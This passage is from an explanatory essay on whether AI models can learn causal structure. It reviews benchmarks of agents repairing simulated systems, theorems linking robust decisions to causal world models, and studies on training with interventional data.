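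GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted for 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's for 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's for 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights were below 4%. Scores varied a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three attempts at the same 54 systems, so small differences between models mean little.

### Nine kinds of hidden cause

Every system contains one of nine causal structures, each designed to defeat a different kind of fix based on correlations alone. In a "confounded reversal", output falls in the records as a control goes up, even though turning the control up would help. The invented drug had the same structure. It saved lives but looked harmful in the records because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases.

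In a "surrogate trap", one control raises the reported output without improving the true output, which the agent never sees. An agent that just maximizes the reported output may therefore recommend a change that achieves nothing. Similarly, the heart drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats without preventing deaths.

In a harder case, the "hidden subtype", a treatment helps some units and harms the others, so its average effect can be misleading. If it raises output by ten points in half of the 400 units and lowers it by ten in the rest, an experiment on all of them will show no average change. The agent has to find a measured signal that separates the two groups and treat only the group that benefits. It must also fix a second, unrelated cause.

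The table gives the share of attempts in which the recommended fix passed, whether or not the explanation did. Opus 5.5 attempted 60 systems of each kind once. Each of the two GPT-6 models attempted six systems of each kind three times, so 6% for those models means one success in 18 attempts.

| Structure | What the agent has to do | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
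| Surrogate trap | Ignore a control that changes only the reported output | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Instrument only | Find the one setting that reaches a hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Selection | Compare experiments, because the records leave out some cases | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded chain | Act on the cause, not on something that merely correlates with output | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Confounded reversal | Move a control in the direction that looks harmful | 38% | 56% | 39% |
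| Dose window | Find a middle dose, because too much or too little fails | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Synergy pair | Combine two controls that work mainly together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Competing causes | Fix two separate causes | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Hidden subtype | Treat only one group, and fix a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The two GPT-6 models usually handled a single misleading correlation. Combining controls is difficult because 25 controls form 300 pairs and an agent can run only 15 experiments, so it needs some clue about which ones to combine. Both GPT-6 models combined controls successfully in at least half of the synergy systems, while Opus 5.5 hardly ever did.

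No model could reliably repair a system that needed two independent fixes. In three of the systems with a hidden subtype, Opus 5.5 identified exactly which group to treat, but each time it left out the fix for the other cause. Models may stop because they have found one real cause, even though the benefit score shows that much of the loss remains. An organization that consults such an agent about a problem with several causes is therefore likely to get a partial remedy, even when the agent's experiments are sound.

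### Where the investigations stopped

Chen and colleagues could simulate every setting an agent tried, so they could see how far each investigation got. The table shows the share of systems in which a model reached each stage in its first run. A "true lever" is a control that acts on the hidden cause.

| Stage reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All 12 models |
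|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a true lever on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 57% | 55% |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 54% | 49% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 6% | 20% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 2% | 20% |
| Also explained the fault correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 2% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always tested the right control in the right direction. When they failed, they had most often missed the right dose or a second control. Opus 5.5 failed more often at the first step, testing none of the right controls individually in about 40% of systems.

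Across all 12 models, an agent that had run a working fix went on to recommend it 95% of the time, but the explanation was correct for only 55% of the working fixes. A factory manager who just wants production restored may not mind a wrong explanation, but someone who plans to apply the same fix elsewhere needs to know why it worked.

Part of the difficulty came from the rules of the test. At each turn, an agent saw only its latest result and its own notes, although it could use code to look at earlier data. GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56% when it saw the full history instead, but GPT-6.1 Sol did no better with it. Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 30%.

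### Answering a question and knowing what to ask

A second part of ACED gives agents causal questions that are already formulated. In one, the agent must find a way to detect medical disorders earlier without causing more false alarms. The agent can collect data and run experiments before answering, but the question specifies which outcomes to compare. In this example, a wider set of blood tests raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false alarms almost unchanged.

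On the simplest questions, such as whether one variable affects another, nine of 17 models scored 96% or higher in at least one of the three setups that allowed data collection. On harder questions and decisions, Claude Opus 5.5's best score was 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 90%. Yet Gemini almost never repaired a failing system. Choosing experiments therefore seems to be a separate skill from answering a well-posed question, so a high score on such questions is a poor guide to whether a model can investigate.

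The GPT-6 models showed the opposite pattern. They led on repairs, but on the harder questions GPT-6 Astra scored between 41% and 77%, depending on the agent's setup. That range suggests that the test format contributed to some of the low scores. Agents had only four turns to answer each question, and a setup that uses turns for planning or code leaves fewer for collecting evidence.

### A script that tests the strongest correlations

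Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program to repair the same systems without a language model. It takes one batch of records and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output. It then tests raising and lowering each of the top three, and searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two.

This script fixed 51% of the 54 systems, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's average of 53%. On the full set of 540, it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. A program that tried controls and doses at random fixed 8.3%.

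The script uses correlations only to choose what to test, then relies on the experiments. It tests each control in both directions, which protects it when a confounder has reversed the correlation. A person who based a recommendation on the strongest correlation alone would not have this protection. However, the script never fixed a system with competing causes or a hidden subtype, and it could not explain the faults well.

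The script also had an advantage over the agents because it kept all its data in memory. When GPT-6 Astra was given the full history, it fixed 65% of the systems in a single run, clearly more than the script. The script would still be a cheap first step for a company with a simple fault, and it provides a baseline that an expensive agent ought to beat.

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, found a larger advantage for a conventional method. They asked agents to draw the causal graph of a system with four to seven variables, using at most a few dozen observations and a limited number of interventions. A standard algorithm identified which variables were linked, then used interventions to orient the links whose direction was still unknown. Of the arrows it drew, 67% were correct, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4 and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did about as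 well as drawing arrows at random.

The algorithm did better largely because it left a link undirected when the evidence was unclear, while the language models tended to choose a direction anyway. Giving the models statistical tools made them run more tests on the existing data, intervene less and draw fewer arrows, but didn't improve their overall scores. Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with interventions than without them. Both models are older than the leaders in ACED, so the gap may have narrowed since.

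### Designing a controlled comparison

The most recent of these tests, *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, a budget for buying observations and experiments. The models had to find which variables directly affect an outcome, and by how much. The variables had meaningless names, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training about topics such as smoking or cancer.

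When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 experiments that varied one factor and held the others fixed, it found exactly the right direct causes in 14 of 15 systems. When the supplied experiments left the other factors free to change, it succeeded in only nine of 15. In a separate test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 the causal graph and asked it only to measure the effects, but in 15 attempts it never ran an experiment that held the other factors fixed. Across all the models and 6,727 attempts, 94.4% of the errors that the researchers could trace in systems with linear effects, and 84.5% in the other systems, arose before the agent had made any comparison that could reveal the effect.

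Some of these errors would not matter to someone making a decision. Suppose a fertilizer raises yield only by making roots grow. The benchmark would count it as a mistake to list fertilizer as a direct cause of yield. But a farmer wants to know the fertilizer's full benefit, and an experiment that changes the fertilizer and lets the roots respond shows that. The agents also made many errors by never testing a variable, and those would matter to the farmer.

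Larger budgets helped the agents test more variables but didn't improve their experiments much. In one set of linear systems, a budget 125 times as large raised the share of fully correct answers from 17% to 78%, but only 15% of attempts at the top budget included a controlled experiment. Limiting how much the agent could buy at once was more cost-effective. It encouraged the agent to run several small experiments instead of a few large ones, and raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 64%.

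Written instructions also helped. When given a five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per system and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and was right in all 15 systems of a fixed set. However, Liu and colleagues let the agents observe every variable, so this result does not show how Astra would do when an important cause is missing from the data and the agent cannot experiment on the factor it suspects.

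## Whether better prediction would close the gap

GPT-6 Astra's controlled experiments suggest an objection to the argument so far. If the severity of a patient's illness explains both the treatment and the death, a system that kept getting better at prediction might eventually have to represent severity and its effects, because nothing else would predict as well. The failures in the earlier cases would then be due to weak models.

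Better prediction would not close the gap for a table of X and Y, because the best possible forecaster is the same in the causal world and the coin world, even though the effect of X is different. But language models learn from much more than tables, and some agents learn by acting.

### Text that reports experiments

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what anyone can infer from observations of a system alone. But a language model's training text also contains trial reports, textbooks and repair manuals, which describe what happened when someone intervened. For example, a model trained on the CAST report can learn from it that encainide and flecainide raised the death rate, without having to infer this from patient records.

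*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a loophole in the theorem. One of its examples is the correlation of about 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel prizes. A table of the two cannot show whether eating more chocolate would win more prizes, but a sentence explaining that wealth drives both can answer the question.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the answer and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They call such a model a "causal parrot". Proving the conjecture would require tracing the relevant facts through the training data, which they consider infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only how well models answer causal questions.

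GPT-3 got 9 questions right in a set of 20 that included "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-4 got all 20 right, but it may have seen the questions in training, because an earlier version of the paper was already online. GPT-4 also answered 15 similar questions correctly when the prompt included worked examples. Six of those questions were about invented things such as "quabs". GPT-4 had no facts about quabs to recall, so it must have applied a general rule, even if the worked examples showed it how.

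Newer evidence fits the conjecture less well. In Vivalt's study, language models beat simple forecasts on trials whose results they could not have seen. They apparently estimated the effects of new interventions by combining what they had learned about others.

A weaker version of the conjecture still seems right. The models get their causal knowledge largely from what people have found out and written down, including their mistakes. A language model trained in 2001 would have picked up the mistaken claim that hormone therapy protects the heart, which appeared in many observational studies. Predicting that text better would have made the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

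### Deciding well when conditions change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that decides well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

In this setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision. Its payoff depends on that decision and the state of the environment. The changes are "local interventions" or random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or flipping yes to no. The agent knows which change has happened but gets no practice under the new conditions. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible one.

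According to the theorem, for almost all such problems, the best decisions under every mixture of local interventions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the payoff. If the agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. The converse also holds, so an approximate causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions.

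The two worlds show why decisions can reveal so much. Suppose a bet costs 65 cents and pays $1 if Y = 1, and someone sets X to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. In the causal world, the chance that Y = 1 is 0.2 + 0.6p, so a good agent accepts the bet only when p is above 0.75. In the coin world the chance is always 0.5, so a good agent always refuses. If the bet costs 45 cents instead, the agent in the causal world switches at a p of about 0.42. Those two switching points are enough to recover both the 0.2 and the 0.6. (The actual proof keeps the payoffs fixed and uses more kinds of intervention.)

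The theorem concerns decisions under changing conditions, so accuracy under one set of conditions does not meet its requirements. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time in both worlds has never had to predict Y after someone set X. The theorem doesn't show how an agent could learn to make such decisions. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. Their result therefore implies that if the data do not determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee good decisions under all these changes.

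A doctor might move to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. To judge these patients' risks without retraining, the doctor would need to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Likewise, to predict asthma patients' risk under a new policy of home care, a pneumonia model would need information about why earlier asthma patients had survived.

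The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It covers someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella after other people have changed the weather, but not someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance to bring rain. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment.

### World models in agents that act

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

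The theorem states that an observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, and 0.03 for one that can handle 501. In the proof, the agent has to choose between two incompatible goals. For example, it might have to choose between getting at most k jams in 50 pulls of a lever and getting more than k. We can estimate roughly how often the lever jams from the value of k at which the agent's preference changes. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to know these probabilities, and we can't infer them from its choices.

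Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though they still failed completely at some. However, the agents had two advantages that a model trained on hospital records lacks. They learned from records of random actions, which amounted to a randomized experiment, and they could see the whole state, so there was no hidden confounder.

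Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and need to do well only on average. Nayebi argues that low regret limits how often an agent can bet on the less likely side. If one side wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent whose success rate is 5% below the best possible can choose the worse side at most 7.5% of the time. With chances of 55% and 45%, that limit rises to 27.5%, so the agent's choices reveal much less when the odds are close.

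Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of the state. Different hidden processes can then produce the same results on every goal of limited length, so we can no longer infer the underlying probabilities from good performance. We can still infer that the agent's memory separates the situations it must tell apart to perform well, but the agent need not learn distinctions that its tasks never test.

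Even a perfect model of what each action does can leave out causal knowledge that matters later. An agent might predict exactly how every available drug changes blood pressure and heart rate without having learned whether either affects the other. It could still choose the best drug, but it might be wrong about what happens when something else changes a patient's heart rate. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in an environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals within it.

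These theorems support part of the original objection, because an agent that acts competently across many tasks must know a good deal about what its actions do. They don't show that the same is true of a model when all we know is that its forecasts are accurate.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's records

An agent that doesn't know the effect of an action may still know how to find out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system can learn this without experimenting during training.

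In one experiment, an agent learned to imitate an expert working on small systems of five variables, A to E. In each system, the expert set every variable in turn, observed the results, and used what it observed to make a particular variable as high as possible. D influenced E only in the test systems, often strongly, so the agent had to discover this influence from its own interventions. The agent earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices were closer to the best ones than to those that simpler rules would make, including two rules based on correlations.

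The agent had learned a procedure that it could apply to new systems. A follow-up experiment confirmed that it had to intervene during the test, not just observe. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment only on those, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

Explanations helped too. In another task, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could follow an experimental procedure after seeing four worked examples and apply it to a feature that was never the correct one in those examples. It did this reliably only when the examples included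 explanations or reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues use these results to answer the causal parrots argument. Experimental results are still experimental data when someone else reads about them, and a model may learn from them how to investigate as well as what the investigators found. But the test systems were small and had no feedback loops, the choice of experiments was narrow, and the expert's demonstrations were nearly perfect. The ACED results suggest that skill at investigating is still incomplete in much newer models, which had also received further training. That skill also doesn't help a hospital model that only turns a patient's record into a risk score, since such a model can't run experiments.

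### More data from interventions

In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested whether increasing the share of experimental records in the training data helps. In each of the artificial test worlds, a hidden confounder makes Y tend to be low when X is high, although raising X would raise Y.

Xun trained small language models with 25.7 million parameters. For each question, the model saw four records from one world and had to give the value of Y if someone set X to a given value. In the first experiment, all four records were observational, and Xun varied the share of training examples that came from interventions.

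| Share of interventional examples | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds with the correct direction of effect | 50% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

These percentages seem to come from only ten worlds each, so the differences between them mean little. The size of the predicted effect is more informative. It more than doubled as the share of interventional examples rose, but the predicted direction stayed wrong on average. Xun concludes that the models learned the size of effects from interventions but copied their direction from the records they were given.

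The result makes sense because a model that has only observational records from a new world can learn the direction of the effect there only from some pattern that the new world shares with the training worlds. Copying the correlation was also a reasonable strategy, since it gave the right direction for most pairs of variables in training.

Xun then trained models only on interventional questions and varied the kind of record that came with each question. The table shows the results for 50 worlds.

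| Records supplied with the question | Correct direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and experimental | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experimental only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Four wrong answers are about as many as chance variation in the records would produce. The model given both kinds of record had also learned to use experiments. When Xun removed the observational records from the prompt, the model gave the correct direction in seven of nine worlds. Doubling the experimental records while keeping the observational ones did not help. With four experimental records and one observational record, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds, but with four observational records it was right in only 17. Xun's explanation is that the model can use experimental evidence, but observational evidence in the prompt suppresses this ability.

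If large models behave the same way, a manager who pastes a small trial's results into a prompt alongside years of sales records could get worse advice than one who supplies the trial alone. The study cannot show whether they do. Xun repeated the comparison with a model of 0.93 billion parameters, still very small by current standards. This model predicted an effect in the wrong direction in 14 of 44 worlds with mixed evidence and in three of 50 with experimental evidence only. But with experimental evidence only, it was right in just 14 of those 50 worlds, because it mostly predicted almost no effect.

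The models also learned a shortcut from interventional data. All the effects in the training worlds were positive. When Xun tested the models on systems from CLadder, the models predicted a positive effect in 96% of the cases where the true effect was negative. Retraining on both positive and negative effects fixed this for worlds like those in training, but not for CLadder.

Real data on interventions are scarce and expensive, so *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) generates artificial data instead. A language model writes a causal model as a computer program, adding one variable at a time, and running the program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention in that causal model. Training on programs with meaningless variable names improved language models' causal reasoning about unfamiliar medical material and on other researchers' tests.

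The questions in this training include a complete description of the causal model, so they teach a language model to work out the consequences of causes it has been given. This is useful to an engineer with a reliable diagram of a machine, but a school district deciding whom to tutor has no comparable causal model.

### A claimed limit on language models

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* argues that more training of the usual kinds cannot work at all. In this paper, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) study Corr2Cause, a test that lists which variables in a system are correlated or independent and asks whether a causal claim must follow. GPT-4 scored 29 on it, on a scale where 100 is perfect and random guessing scores about 20. (The score, called F1, combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true claims that the model finds.)

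The theorem concerns a model that gives a score to each possible answer. It limits the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer:

score of right answer − score of wrong answer ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

Here δ measures how different the two cases look to the model, κ limits the size of its internal representations, and B limits how heavily it can weight their features. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 cuts the largest possible gap to a tenth. Roy and Parbhoo argue that descriptions of different causal graphs become more alike as the number of variables grows, and that any model of this kind must therefore eventually fail.

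The inequality is sound, but its assumptions may not hold for current language models. It assumes that B stays bounded and that training is "lazy", meaning that a network's internal features stay almost fixed and only the weights on them change. Large networks generally learn new features during training. A model that writes out its reasoning can also turn a small difference in the question into a large difference in its reasoning, so that δ is no longer small.

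*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on Corr2Cause by giving them instructions for a standard causal discovery algorithm. With a single prompt, the models scored 66 and 65. Splitting the algorithm into four prompts raised the scores to 84 and 80 without further training. These models, now old themselves, had therefore already partly overcome the weakness behind GPT-4's low score.

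Roy and Parbhoo also confuse missing evidence with an inflexible model in their examples. They compare a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, with a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, and say that the two require opposite answers. But both imply the same pattern of correlation and independence, so no method could distinguish them using only the statements in the test. A more flexible model would not supply the missing evidence.

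The proposed workaround doesn't add new information about the system either. A program asks an unmodified language model questions such as whether V₃ would change if someone set V₁, then uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. Nobody actually sets any variable, and the language model has only the original statements to go on. The method raised one model's score from 34 to 93, so breaking the problem into small questions evidently helps with the reasoning.

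Another test used graphs with up to 24 variables. The accuracy of a fine-tuned model with 355 million parameters fell to 35% on the largest graphs. The correct answer to every question was "no", so a program that always said "no" would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether a model can recognize a real cause.

### What the training data have to contain

In the coin world, training on the outcomes of interventions could help because it rewards the right answer. A model that forecasts an 80% chance that Y = 1 whenever X = 1 has an expected Brier score of 0.16 on ordinary records, which is the best possible. When someone has set X to 1, the true chance is 50%, so the same forecast has an expected score of 0.34. A forecast of 50% would score better, at 0.25.

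But the data must also show which values someone set by intervening. If 1% of the cases with X = 1 came from interventions but were not labeled as such, the best single forecast for all cases with X = 1 would be 79.7%. A model trained on these data would learn almost nothing from the interventions. Descriptions of how the data were produced, which scientific papers usually provide, may therefore be as valuable as the outcomes.

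Other training signals can help in narrower ways. Rewards for acting can teach an agent what its actions do, if it can try enough of them and see the results. This is practical for a company testing renewal messages, but much less so for a central bank. Training on simulators can teach correct reasoning about a known mechanism, but the answers are only as good as the simulator. Training on records of experiments can teach a model how to investigate, which helps if someone then lets it run a test.

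Researchers have to measure case by case how far knowledge of tested interventions extends to untested ones. Vivalt's results are encouraging for economics trials, but results on silencing genes in new cell lines are more mixed.

More records of the same kind cannot close the gap, even if they make the forecasts very accurate. Ten million more hospital records would still not show how pneumonia patients with asthma fare at home.
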